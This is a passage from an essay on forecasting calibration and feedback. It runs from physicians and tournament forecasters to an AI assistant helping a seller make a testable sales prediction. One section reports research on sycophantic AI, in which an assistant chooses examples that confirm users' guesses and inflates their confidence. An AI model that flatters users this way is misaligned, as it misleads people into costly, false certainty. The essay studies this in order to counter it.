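Part of the trouble was that physicians did not follow up every patient. A companion study by Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not X-ray every patient who had it. They came to favour the signs that were associated with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed, although other signs predicted the disease better across all patients.

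For example, suppose 200 patients have a cough, and half of them have crackling sounds in the chest. Twenty of those 100 have pneumonia, and so do 15 of the 100 without crackles. A physician who X-rays only the patients with crackles finds 20 cases, all with crackles. The other 15 recover at home or see someone else. From her experience, pneumonia seems always to come with crackles, but crackles raise the chance of pneumonia only from 15% to 20%.

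X-raying only some patients can explain why physicians trusted the wrong signs. It doesn't explain an estimate of 88% nearly as well, because the same physician would also see 80 clear X-rays, which ought to lower her estimate. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so by "88%" she may partly have meant "I had better act as if this is pneumonia" rather than a frequency. Meteorologists also state probabilities routinely, and most physicians don't. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes differences in feedback with differences in practice and incentives.

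Physicians still overestimate the chance of disease. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports a survey in which 553 American practitioners estimated that chance in four common situations. According to *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, senior physicians put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, while the research literature supports 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray they said 50%, when the right answer was 10% to 19%. Their estimates were closer to the evidence than those of residents (doctors in training), so experience may have helped a little. The survey used written scenarios, though, and the physicians might do better with real patients.

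### The Good Judgment Project

Comparing professions cannot show the effect of feedback, because meteorologists and physicians differ in too many other ways. A forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, came closer to an experiment. From 2011, five university teams competed to forecast events such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the win to training, teamwork and prediction markets, grouping the best performers into teams of "superforecasters", and better ways of combining forecasts.

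*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of the project's volunteers on 344 questions, leaving out the superforecasters. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Reviews of earlier research, mostly in laboratories, put the usual gap between confidence and accuracy at about nine percentage points. But when the volunteers said they were 100% sure, they were right only 84% of the time. Their ratings of their own expertise on a question had little relation to their accuracy.

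The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The table gives the averages for each group. (Moore and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.)

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
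| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Assignment was random, so these differences are good evidence that training and teamwork caused improvements. Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork by raising accuracy. Mellers and colleagues also found gains from both during the first two years (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training experiment through four tournaments. Training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. In the second year, the average score was 0.39 without training and 0.34 with it, on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The training taught forecasters, among other things, to find a comparison class (a set of similar past events) and to start from how often the outcome in question had occurred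 in that set. When trained forecasters labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, the use of comparison classes was associated with the best scores.

Another label, "post-mortem analysis", was associated with by far the worst scores. This doesn't show that post-mortems are harmful, because people usually conduct them after a forecast has gone badly. The labels describe what forecasters chose to do, so they are weaker evidence than the random assignment.

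The effect of feedback is harder to isolate because everyone in the tournament received Brier scores, updated whenever a question closed. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback mattered, but their data give little direct support. Forecasters were well calibrated from the outset, and those in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first. The paper is inconsistent about whether calibration improved within a single year. Chang and colleagues also found no significant benefit from having taken part before. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both had an average Brier score of 0.39.

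Feedback may still have helped. Veterans had chosen to come back, and from the third year some of the "newcomers" had already forecast for rival teams. Results also arrived slowly, because the average question stayed open for 114 days. The average volunteer forecast 65 questions, and so received far fewer results than a meteorologist does. The training itself included an exercise in which people answered test questions, said how confident they were, and then learned how accurate they had been. That feedback may explain part of the apparent effect of instruction.

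Chang and colleagues found more support for one form of practice: people who made more forecasts per question, mostly by revising earlier ones, tended to be more accurate. But forecasters chose how often to revise, and keen forecasters may revise more. Also, anyone who updates a forecast after reading the news will score better on the remaining days without having become a better judge.

Selection accounts for some of the project's success, though nobody knows how much. The volunteers came from professional societies, research centres and science blogs. More than 99% had finished college, and many spent several hours a week on the task for a few hundred dollars a year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and that their individual skill was consistent over time. Education could have helped the group a good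 deal. Moore and colleagues are reluctant to credit it because it only weakly predicted who did well, but it could hardly predict much in a group made up almost entirely of graduates.

The organisers also used scores to identify who was forecasting well and to form the project's elite teams. This use did not depend on anyone learning from the scores. A developer comparing versions of an assistant would use scores in the same way.

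### Why experience can teach nothing

People can see plenty of results and still learn little. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that this often happens when cues predict events only on average, because people look for rules that work every time. Suppose the café is busy on seven out of ten sunny Sundays. An owner who has noticed the pattern will soon see a quiet one, and may drop a useful rule. Citing Brehmer's work, Larrick and Feiler add that people left to themselves may attend to the wrong cues, and that their memories of past cases are biased.

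Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described a different obstacle in 1978, which would remain even if people remembered everything perfectly. Managers see how the people they hired turn out, but seldom learn what happened to the people they rejected.

Suppose a manager hires 50 of 100 applicants and, without realising it, picks no better than chance. Sixty of the 100 would succeed in the job without training, so she hires about 30 of them. The company then trains all 50 recruits, which raises their success rate from 60% to 80%, and 40 of them do well. About 30 of those would have succeeded without the training, which accounts for the other ten. Her judgement contributed nothing, because the 50 people she turned away would have done just as well with the same training. To her, though, 40 successes out of 50 look like proof that she can spot talent.

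She would get encouraging results even if her judgement were worse than chance, because the training turns half of the likely failures into successes. Say only 20 of her 50 recruits would have succeeded without training, compared with 40 of the 50 people she rejected. The training would help 15 of the other 30 recruits succeed, so she would see 35 successes, or 70%.

Asking her for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If 80% of recruits succeed, she can write "80%" beside every name and be perfectly calibrated, but she will be no more useful than the forecaster who says 30% every morning. To find out whether she can pick good recruits, she needs to rank the applicants before hiring, hire a few from the bottom of the list, and see whether those she ranked higher do better. To measure the effect of the training, the company has to delay it for some randomly chosen recruits.

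The example contains two problems. Selective feedback means people see results only for the options they chose. A treatment effect means that something done after the judgement, or because of it, changes the result. The typhoid physician's hands had a treatment effect because they spread the disease he was predicting. A developer who hears only from users who followed an assistant's advice has both problems, which is why the UK advice trial needed its control group.

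Feedback can also be incomplete for an option that someone did choose. If the café bakes 40 croissants and sells 31, the owner knows that customers wanted 31. If she sells all 40, demand could have been 41 or 70. Larrick and Feiler report that people who learn about demand this way come to underestimate it, even when they are trained in the basics of supply management and have incentives to be accurate.

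### Sorting users' questions

Expertise varies from task to task, so an assistant should classify each user's question separately instead of treating "health" or "business" as one category. Five checks follow from the research.

1. **Is there a regular pattern?** If similar cases have gone in all directions, the assistant can describe the range, but one success or failure will teach the user almost nothing.
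2. **Will a result appear?** If nobody can say what would count as being wrong, there is nothing to bring back.
3. **How soon?** A result that takes years may arrive after the user has forgotten her reasons. An earlier sign can stand in for it, provided that the sign really predicts the later result.
4. **Will the user see the cases not chosen?** If not, she needs a comparison from somewhere else, such as other people who chose differently.
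5. **Does the advice change the result?** If it does, the outcome reflects both the judgement and what people did because of it. Only a comparison with similar cases that went without the advice can separate them.

The first check can have different results for the user and the assistant. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with the results of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Statistical methods are better than people at finding weak patterns, and they apply them consistently, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula needs many similar cases, a measurable result and fairly stable conditions. A user who opens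 one café in her life doesn't have many cases to learn from, but an assistant could draw on thousands of openings if somebody has recorded them.

Applied to five requests, the checks give roughly these answers:

| User's question | Regular pattern? | Result? | How soon? | Sees the alternatives? | Advice changes result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does my program crash? | Strong | Clear | Minutes | Yes, by running them | Yes, but she can undo it |
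| Will this diet work for me? | Moderate | Clear for weight, poor for health | Weeks to decades | No | Yes |
| Will my business idea succeed? | Weak | Fairly clear | Months to years | Rarely | Yes |
| Why has my partner become distant? | Weak | Seldom clear | Unknown | No | Yes, often strongly |
| Should I report a friend's false expenses? | Only for the consequences | None that settles it | – | No | Yes |

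Debugging is close to a kind environment. The programmer changes a line, runs the program and sees whether it still crashes. She can restore the old line to confirm that the change made the difference, so a treatment effect does not mislead her. But feedback on whether the design will still be easy to work with next year is slow and ambiguous, and quick success in fixing crashes could make both her and the assistant too confident about the design.

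A user on a diet can weigh herself often, but the readings are easy to misinterpret. Weight changes from day to day, and people tend to start dieting when they are heavier than usual, so some of them would have lost weight anyway. She also never learns what she would have weighed on a different diet. Trials with comparison groups are a better basis for the assistant's forecast than her own readings, though these can show whether she is following the expected course. She will learn very little from her own experience about how the diet will affect her heart in thirty years.

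The user will probably see the result of her business idea only once, and that result depends on how hard she works, which depends in turn on how encouraging the assistant was. The survival rate of similar businesses is the best starting point for judging the idea. Smaller questions within the plan, such as how much she will take on Sundays in June, have faster and clearer answers. If she gives up the idea on the assistant's advice, nobody will find out whether the advice was right, so the assistant's record will contain mainly the ideas it failed to discourage.

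Most of the checks fail for the partner's motives. The assistant has heard only one side, no event is likely to reveal a motive conclusively, and the advice can cause the behavior that seems to confirm it. If the assistant tells the user that her partner is probably hiding something, she may start checking his phone, and he may become more guarded, which makes the suspicion look correct. The typhoid physician also caused the outcomes that seemed to confirm his predictions. An assistant can still help by offering other explanations and suggesting that the user ask her partner, but it should not treat the partner's guardedness as evidence that its prediction was correct.

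The moral question depends partly on factual ones. Similar cases may indicate whether the employer is likely to dismiss the friend or keep the report confidential, and the user may learn the answers within weeks. She cannot learn from any outcome how much loyalty should weigh against honesty. If the friend loses his job, she will know more about the employer, but she will still have to decide for herself whether reporting him was right.

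## Turning a user's belief into a prediction that can be checked

Users rarely state their beliefs in a form that events could contradict, even when the subject allows it. For example, an online seller might tell an assistant that his new insulated lunch box is going to sell, and that he is about to spend $20,000 on stock. His sales records will show within months how many people bought it. But he has not said how many would count as success, and his wording encourages the assistant to agree.

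### How true examples can mislead

An assistant can please the user without saying anything false, for example by mentioning three similar products that did well and some real, enthusiastic reviews. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that such examples would mislead even a perfectly logical listener.

In their model, a person has some initial evidence, considers several hypotheses, and names one of them to the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores what the person said and draws its examples from the world as it is. With enough examples, the person's belief settles on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses. A sycophantic assistant instead draws examples that would be typical if the named hypothesis were true. The person takes them for a fair sample and applies Bayes' rule:

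new belief in h ∝ (probability of the example if h is true) × (old belief in h).

The reasoning is correct, but the examples depend on what the person said and carry no information about the world.

Suppose a seller is 60% sure that his product will sell. Customers' comments are 80% favourable for products that will sell and 40% favourable for products that won't. He tells the assistant that his product will sell, and it shows him ten comments typical of a success, eight of them favourable. His belief rises to about 98%, whether or not the product will sell. If it won't, a fair sample of ten would typically contain four favourable comments, and his belief would fall to about 3%.

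Batista and Griffiths assume that people name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so 60 of the 100 sellers say "it will sell" and 40 say "it won't". The assistant pushes most of the 60 towards certainty that it will sell and most of the 40 towards certainty that it won't. The average belief stays at 60%, and nearly everyone is more certain, but the group knows no more than before. Real people probably name the hypothesis they think more likely every time, which is worse because all 100 would then say "it will sell" and the average would rise regardless of the truth.

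The researchers tested the model on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle, in which participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "increases by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After the first round, an assistant running on GPT-5.1 chose the sequences, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

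| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the assistant had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

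Someone who guesses that the rule is "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed. But that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show which is right. Seeing 2-8-14 would rule the guess out. The assistant without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm users' guesses.

The difference between that default assistant and the random sequences is too large to be due to chance. Confirming and contradicting sequences clearly differed in their effect on confidence, but not clearly in how many people found the rule. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, so some of the most confused people may be missing. Even if all the missing people had failed, roughly a quarter of the random group would have found the rule. The task took about five minutes and its subject didn't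 matter to the participants, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a man with a supplier waiting.

Most people in the random group still did not find the rule. They mainly learned that they had been wrong, which is very useful to know before spending $20,000. An assistant could give the seller the same chance to find out he is wrong by working out with him what would count against his belief before either of them looks for examples.

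### Wording the claim

The assistant can begin by restating the belief and asking whether it has understood. It might say that the user seems to expect the lunch box to pay for itself. He agrees, but adds that it must do so by the end of August, when he needs the money for Christmas stock. Restating takes one message and often brings out a condition like this. However, the assistant may replace the belief with one that is easier to check, such as "customers will rate it highly", and the user may accept the substitute out of politeness.

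Next, the assistant asks the user what he would expect to see if he were right and if he were wrong. If he is right, strangers will pay full price within the first few weeks. If he is wrong, they will look at the page and leave, and sales will come only with discounts. His friends will praise the lunch box either way, so their praise is not evidence. People tend to look only for what would happen if they were right, so the assistant has to ask about the other case. Sometimes the user can explain away every result, for instance by saying that slow sales would only mean word had not spread yet. The assistant can then ask how slow sales would have to be to count against his belief, because if he can't answer, he doesn't yet have a prediction.

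The claim then needs a date, a threshold and a source. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later settle them. The agents must define every important term. If they ask whether two presidents will "meet", for example, they must specify whether a video call counts. They must also give both a start date and an end date, and name a source that is certain to exist by the end date and contain the answer.

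For the seller, "sold" should mean paid for and not returned. He spends $20,000 on 1,000 lunch boxes and keeps $32 from each $40 sale after postage and fees, so the threshold is 625 sales, where he recovers his money. "The lunch box will do well this spring" is a poor prediction because he could sell 200, lose most of his money, and still call that a decent start. A good version is "If I order 1,000 lunch boxes, I will sell at least 625 at $40 between 1 March and 31 August, not counting returns, according to my shop's sales report."

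Bosse and colleagues told their agents to move thresholds to where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally where a forecaster would give it a probability between 30% and 70%. That helps them compare forecasters, because everyone gets easy questions right. But moving the seller's threshold would be a mistake, because the seller needs to know about 625, the point where buying the stock stops losing money, even if reaching it is nearly certain.

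They also recommend replacing a vague event with a concrete stand-in, such as a number of missiles fired instead of "war". The stand-in is easier to define, but it can miss what the user cares about. If the seller's claim didn't specify a price, he could reach 625 by cutting the price to $25 and still lose money. He could also keep the price and spend $10,000 on advertising. The assistant can check for such gaps by asking him to imagine that the prediction has come true and he is disappointed anyway, and to say what went wrong. If he mentions advertising, the claim should include a limit on advertising spending.

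### Two probabilities and a base rate

Before giving its own estimate, the assistant now asks the seller how likely he thinks the claim is. He says 85%. The order matters because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If the assistant opened with 40% and the seller answered 50%, nobody could tell what he had believed before or later work out whether the conversation had improved his judgement.

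It is hard to say how strongly an assistant's estimate would influence the user's. Users of the deliberately biased assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment do not seem to have just copied its figures. But asking for the user's estimate before giving the assistant's takes only a few seconds. His answer can still misrepresent what he believes if the assistant's earlier questions have made its doubts obvious, or if he inflates his number to defend a decision he has already made.

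The model may also anchor on the seller's estimate of 85%, for the same reasons that it agrees with users in general. A developer can prevent this by having the model estimate the chance in a separate run that includes the product's details but not the seller's opinion.

The assistant then adds a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Suppose the seller has launched eight products, and three of them sold 625 units within six months. The starting estimate would then be about 38%. This estimate depends on which products count as similar, and the seller may object that five of the eight were phone cases. Eight launches is also a small sample. The assistant can offer a second comparison, such as other kitchen products in shops of his size, and show both figures instead of picking the one that supports its own view.

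Base rates are useful to the assistant too, because a model left to its own judgement may share some of the seller's optimism about plans. About 71% of Bosse and colleagues' questions ended in "no", including almost all of those about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. The models they tested had researched each question, but their average forecasts implied that only about 60% would end in "no".

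After seeing the base rate and the assistant's estimate of 45%, the seller lowers his figure to 70%. The assistant should record both of his figures and let him decide the second. If it argues until he says 45%, his final figure only repeats the assistant's estimate.

### A test that could fail

The seller hasn't spent his $20,000 yet, so he may be able to test his belief first. The assistant looks for the cheapest test that would come out differently if he were wrong.

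His own plan is to show the lunch box to 20 friends and ask whether they like it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that most of them say yes if the product will sell, and a 90% chance if it won't. Their approval should then raise his confidence that it will sell from 70% to only 71%, but in practice it would probably make him much surer. Researchers who ran a trial of business training wrote on the economics site VoxEU that entrepreneurs with no clear hypothesis to test typically ask, "Do you like our idea?"

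In a pre-order test, the seller asks people for money instead. He puts up a page with photographs of a sample and the real price, and takes orders. He states on the page that the lunch boxes will ship in ten weeks if enough people order, and that otherwise everyone gets a refund. His shop expects about 30,000 visitors between March and August, so he needs roughly 21 buyers per 1,000 visitors to sell 625. He shows the page to 1,000 visitors and sets the pass mark at 21 orders.

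To see how much this could teach him, suppose there are only two possibilities: 3% of visitors will buy, which means 900 sales by August, or 1% will, which means 300. With a 3% rate, the test would produce at least 21 orders about 97% of the time. With a 1% rate, it would do so less than 1% of the time. A failed test should therefore cut his belief from 70% to about 7%. (Whether a test is worth its cost and delay is a separate matter, and some purchases are too small to justify one.)

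This test can go wrong in several ways. If the visitors come from his mailing list, they are his most loyal customers and will buy more than strangers would. The ten-week wait will put some people off. Luck also matters. If the true rate is exactly 2.1%, anything from 12 to 30 orders would be unsurprising. The assistant should raise these problems before the test, because afterwards he will be tempted to blame the wait for a low result, such as 14 orders, and to overlook the mailing list's effect on a high one, such as 28. He could also agree in advance to a trial batch of 200 lunch boxes if the result is within five orders of the mark.

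A start-up in the training trial used a rule of this sort. Inkdome planned a search engine for finding tattoo artists and wrote down four hypotheses: that people with tattoos use different artists, that they look for them online, that the search takes time, and that they find all the information they need online. Before interviewing 50 potential customers, it decided to go ahead only if each hypothesis reached 60% support. The last one failed, and Inkdome dropped the search engine. The interviews had shown that people lacked information about which artists were reliable, so Inkdome tested an online advice service and decided to invest in that instead. The 60% threshold was arbitrary, and interview answers are weaker evidence than orders. But because Inkdome had set the rule beforehand, it could not treat support for three of the four hypotheses as enough to go ahead.

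### What to write down

The last step is to record everything before the test begins. The seller's record might look like this, shown next to the kind most conversations produce.

| Item | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It will do well this spring | If I order 1,000, at least 625 sell at $40 from 1 March to 31 August, not counting returns |
| Source | None | The shop's sales report, read on 1 October |
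| Seller's probability | "Pretty sure" | 85%, then 70% after seeing the base rate |
| Base rate | None | Three of eight earlier launches |
| Assistant's probability | "Great idea" | 45% |
| Test | Ask friends | Real pre-orders from 1,000 visitors |
| Decision | Order the stock | Over 26 orders: buy 1,000. From 16 to 26: buy 200. Under 16: stop |

The main claim in the good record applies only if he orders 1,000. If the test fails and he stops, there will be no sales figures to judge his 70% forecast by. The assistant should therefore also ask for his probability that the test will bring in at least 21 orders, since he will learn that result whatever he decides.

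For a small decision, one sentence with a date and a probability is enough. Few people would fill in a seven-row record about which film to watch, and an assistant that required one would soon lose its users.

### Trials with entrepreneurs

The best evidence that this way of thinking changes decisions comes from business training given by people. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues reported the first trial in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). They gave 116 Italian start-ups ten sessions of training, which taught them to interview customers, run surveys and test early products. Within those sessions, 59 start-ups chosen at random also learned to set out a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses that could prove false, and test them. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, the training included setting clear thresholds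 for deciding whether a hypothesis had held up.

This is a demanding comparison because the control group also gathered evidence. An assistant that only advised the seller to do market research would be treating him like a member of the control group.

During roughly the first year, 24 of the 59 trained start-ups abandoned their project, compared with 20 of the 57 in the control group. The trained group made major changes of direction 26 times, and the control group 12 times. INSEAD Knowledge's *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*, by one of the researchers, puts average revenue at €7,800 with the training and €900 without it. Those averages depend on a small number of start-ups, since only nine in one group and eight in the other had earned any revenue, according to VoxEU's account.

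*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined the first trial with three new ones, in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. About a third of all firms abandoned their project, and the training made firms 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so. The estimate was positive in each trial, ranging from 3.5 points in the original to 15.8 in Turin. Trained firms also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

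Across all four trials, trained firms did not change direction more often in total, contrary to one of the original findings. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to change direction exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that a theory helps people find a better idea sooner and makes them demand more of any idea before they commit to it.

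Trained firms earned €6,999 more on average, but this average is sensitive to a few firms that earned most of the money. One took in €1.49 million, which alone raises the average of a group of 380 firms by about €3,900. In three of the four individual trials, the difference in revenue could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that training affected whether firms abandoned projects is stronger.

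It is harder to establish whether firms were wise to abandon these projects, because nobody knows how the projects would have done, just as the manager doesn't know how the applicants she rejected would have performed. Higher average revenue suggests that firms were not mostly dropping their best ideas, but it doesn't show that each decision was right. On VoxEU, the researchers warn that the method may steer people towards ideas that are easy to test, and that a naive founder might pursue a breakthrough that a careful one would drop.

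The larger study is also not fully independent of the first, because it includes the original 116 firms and was run by several of the same researchers. The instructors knew which version they were teaching. The training raised the average score for how scientifically founders made decisions by only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Users could consult an assistant on more decisions than a ten-session course can cover, but a seller who opens a chat window for encouragement may be less willing to answer awkward questions than a founder who has given up his Saturdays for a course.

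### Working systems and proposals

Software can already do part of this work. Bosse and colleagues' system starts from a text such as a news article or a company report. An AI agent searches the web and proposes rough questions, and another agent turns each one into a precise question with rules for settling it. Separate agents check whether each question is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically. The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. A few months later, three copies of one model looked up the answers, and a different model decided the cases where they disagreed.

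An expert forecaster then settled 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. Three had no valid answer, and the system had made four mistakes in all. Bosse and colleagues therefore estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system settled about 95% correctly. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, about 8% have to be withdrawn.

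Those figures cover only the questions that remained after the system discarded nearly nine drafts in ten, some for being dull or repetitive rather than vague. An assistant talking to the seller can ask him what he meant, but it cannot discard his question and pick a better one, so it would probably produce more faulty claims than we would expect from the 96% figure.

Some of the system's mistakes came from its sources. One stopped publishing during a US government shutdown, and two others never carried the figures that the questions relied on. The models also tended to conclude that an event had not happened when a search found no mention of it. That is reasonable for a war but not for an obscure official notice, and still less for a private matter such as whether the seller's customers came back. That answer is in his own sales report, so he would have to share it. The system also does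 not yet handle questions that begin with "if", and most of a user's questions about decisions are of that kind. Bosse and colleagues consider handling them a promising next step.

The conversation itself is closer to "reflection scaffolding", an idea in *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought. An AI coach would let the user do most of the talking, ask probing questions, push back where something seems wrong, and plan experiments and later check-ins with them. Forethought presents this as a rough sketch, not a tested product, though it notes that many people already use ordinary chatbots for something similar. It also warns that the people with the most to gain may be the least likely to use such a coach. A seller who is sure of his lunch box has no reason to look for one, which is an argument for building the procedure into the assistant he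 already uses. The assistant could then offer to help with a prediction when he mentions the $20,000.

An earlier proposal, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), describes "reliability tracking", which would collect public figures' past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind against what happened. Forethought reports that early prototypes exist. For vague statements, it suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. Suppose "it will do well" has a 50% chance of meaning at least 625 sales and a 50% chance of meaning at least 300. If the seller sells 400, the statement counts as half true. There is no better option for a pundit's old remarks, but the assistant can avoid the vagueness by asking the seller for a number at the start.

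Forethought also worries that people would protect their scores by saying only safe and boring things, and suggests tracking who makes interesting claims. A seller with a personal record could protect his score by predicting that he will sell at least ten lunch boxes. This is harder to do when the threshold comes from his costs, because a forecast of ten sales doesn't help him decide whether to buy a thousand.

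## Returning results so that the user learns from them

Suppose the seller's pre-order test brings in 29 orders, enough to meet the target he set. He buys 1,000 lunch boxes and raises his probability of selling at least 625 from 70% to 90%. On 1 October his sales report shows 540 sales. After postage and fees, they brought in $17,280, which is $2,720 less than he spent.

The assistant should show the user the claim in its original wording, with each probability he gave and its date. Then it should state the result, show the prediction alongside similar ones, and tell him what conclusion the whole group supports. It should do this for both successes and failures, because people would like an assistant that reminded them only of their correct forecasts but would learn nothing from it.

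### Showing the original forecast

People looking back on an event tend to think they saw it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied this bias using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their original probabilities, and then to say which events had happened.

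About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the fitted line, a student who gave such an event 30% would typically remember giving it about 65%, though some points on the line are based on very few answers. For events that had not happened, the bias was weaker and could have been due to chance.

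Making a forecast gave little protection. Students who had made none, and had to say what they would have predicted before the trip, erred in the same direction about as often. An assistant therefore can't rely on the seller to recall the number he typed, because by October he may sincerely remember having had doubts about the lunch box all along.

Fischhoff and Beyth explain how misremembering a forecast hurts learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% may decide to prepare better for 50% events, and the next 30% event will surprise her again. If she saw her original figure, she would learn that her information leaves plenty of room for surprises. The essay *Hindsight bias* quotes Fischhoff's later remark that people who underestimate past surprises subject their beliefs to "inordinately weak tests".

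The assistant should copy the old record of a forecast word for word instead of summarising it, whether the forecast was the user's or its own. A language model that writes a summary after seeing the result might make the forecast look wiser than it was.

### Judging the decision separately

The loss alone doesn't show that the seller was foolish to buy the stock, though he may now think so and may be right. If 90% was a fair estimate, about one in ten purchases like this will fail, and he would be wrong to stop making them.

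Judging a decision by how it turned out is called outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made, along with the results. The students rated the thinking as better when the result was good, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer et al., 2023) reports a replication with 692 that found the same bias.

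An assistant can counter this by judging the decision on what the seller knew in March. He ran a proper test and followed the rule he had written down. More usefully, the sales report shows that his shop had 20,000 visitors between March and August, not the 30,000 he expected, and that 2.7% of them bought a lunch box. The test had predicted 2.9%, so it worked well, but his estimate of visitors was too high.

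Whether that was a bad mistake depends on what he could have known. If his shop also had about 20,000 visitors in each of the last two springs, he should have checked. Not checking would have been just as careless if a lucky mention in a magazine had brought in the other 10,000. People seldom ask for a review of a success, so the assistant should offer to review good results too.

### How little a few results show

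The seller's failed forecast is also very weak evidence about whether he is overconfident. Suppose a user often says she is 80% sure, and before seeing any results we think she is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or 65% of the time. If her first prediction fails, the chance that she is overconfident rises from 50% to 64%. If instead three of her first five predictions come true, it rises to only 62%. A perfectly calibrated person would get three or fewer right out of five about a quarter of the time.

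To see how many results she needs, we can compare the gap between 80% and 65% with the standard error, which measures how far her observed success rate is likely to stray from her true one by luck. With n predictions, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / n).

With five predictions it is 21 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. The 15-point gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

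n = (2 / 0.15)² × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 40.

Even with 40 predictions, luck will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. A user needs about 80 for a four-in-five chance of reaching the threshold. If she records one such prediction a month, she would take more than three years to make 40, and her judgement might well change in that time. The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent. If she launches five products during the same recession and they all fail, the failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

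If three of a user's five predictions came true, an assistant can truthfully tell her so and add that five predictions are too few to show a pattern. It should not tell her that she is overconfident, or congratulate her on her calibration if four came true.

### Working with five results

When a user's record is short, the assistant can pool her predictions instead of waiting for 40 at exactly 80%. It can compare her average confidence across all her predictions with the share that came true, as Moore and colleagues did for tournament forecasters. But opposite errors can cancel out. If she is too sure about sales and not sure enough about delivery times, her average confidence could still match the share that came true.

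The assistant can also use other people's results to estimate how often a user's predictions come true. Suppose similar people who say they are 80% sure are right 70% of the time, and the developer gives this pattern the same weight as 20 of the user's own predictions. If she has made five predictions at 80% and three came true, the combined estimate is (14 + 3) / 25, or 68%. If all five came true, it is 76%. Her own results move the estimate only a little at first, but they come to outweigh the pattern from other people as her record grows. The assistant should tell her which part of the estimate comes from other people.

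Practice questions with known answers supply results much faster. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes experiments in which people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a user could answer 200 questions for an assistant in an afternoon. But the gains carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Someone who learns to be less sure about general knowledge may therefore remain just as sure about his products.

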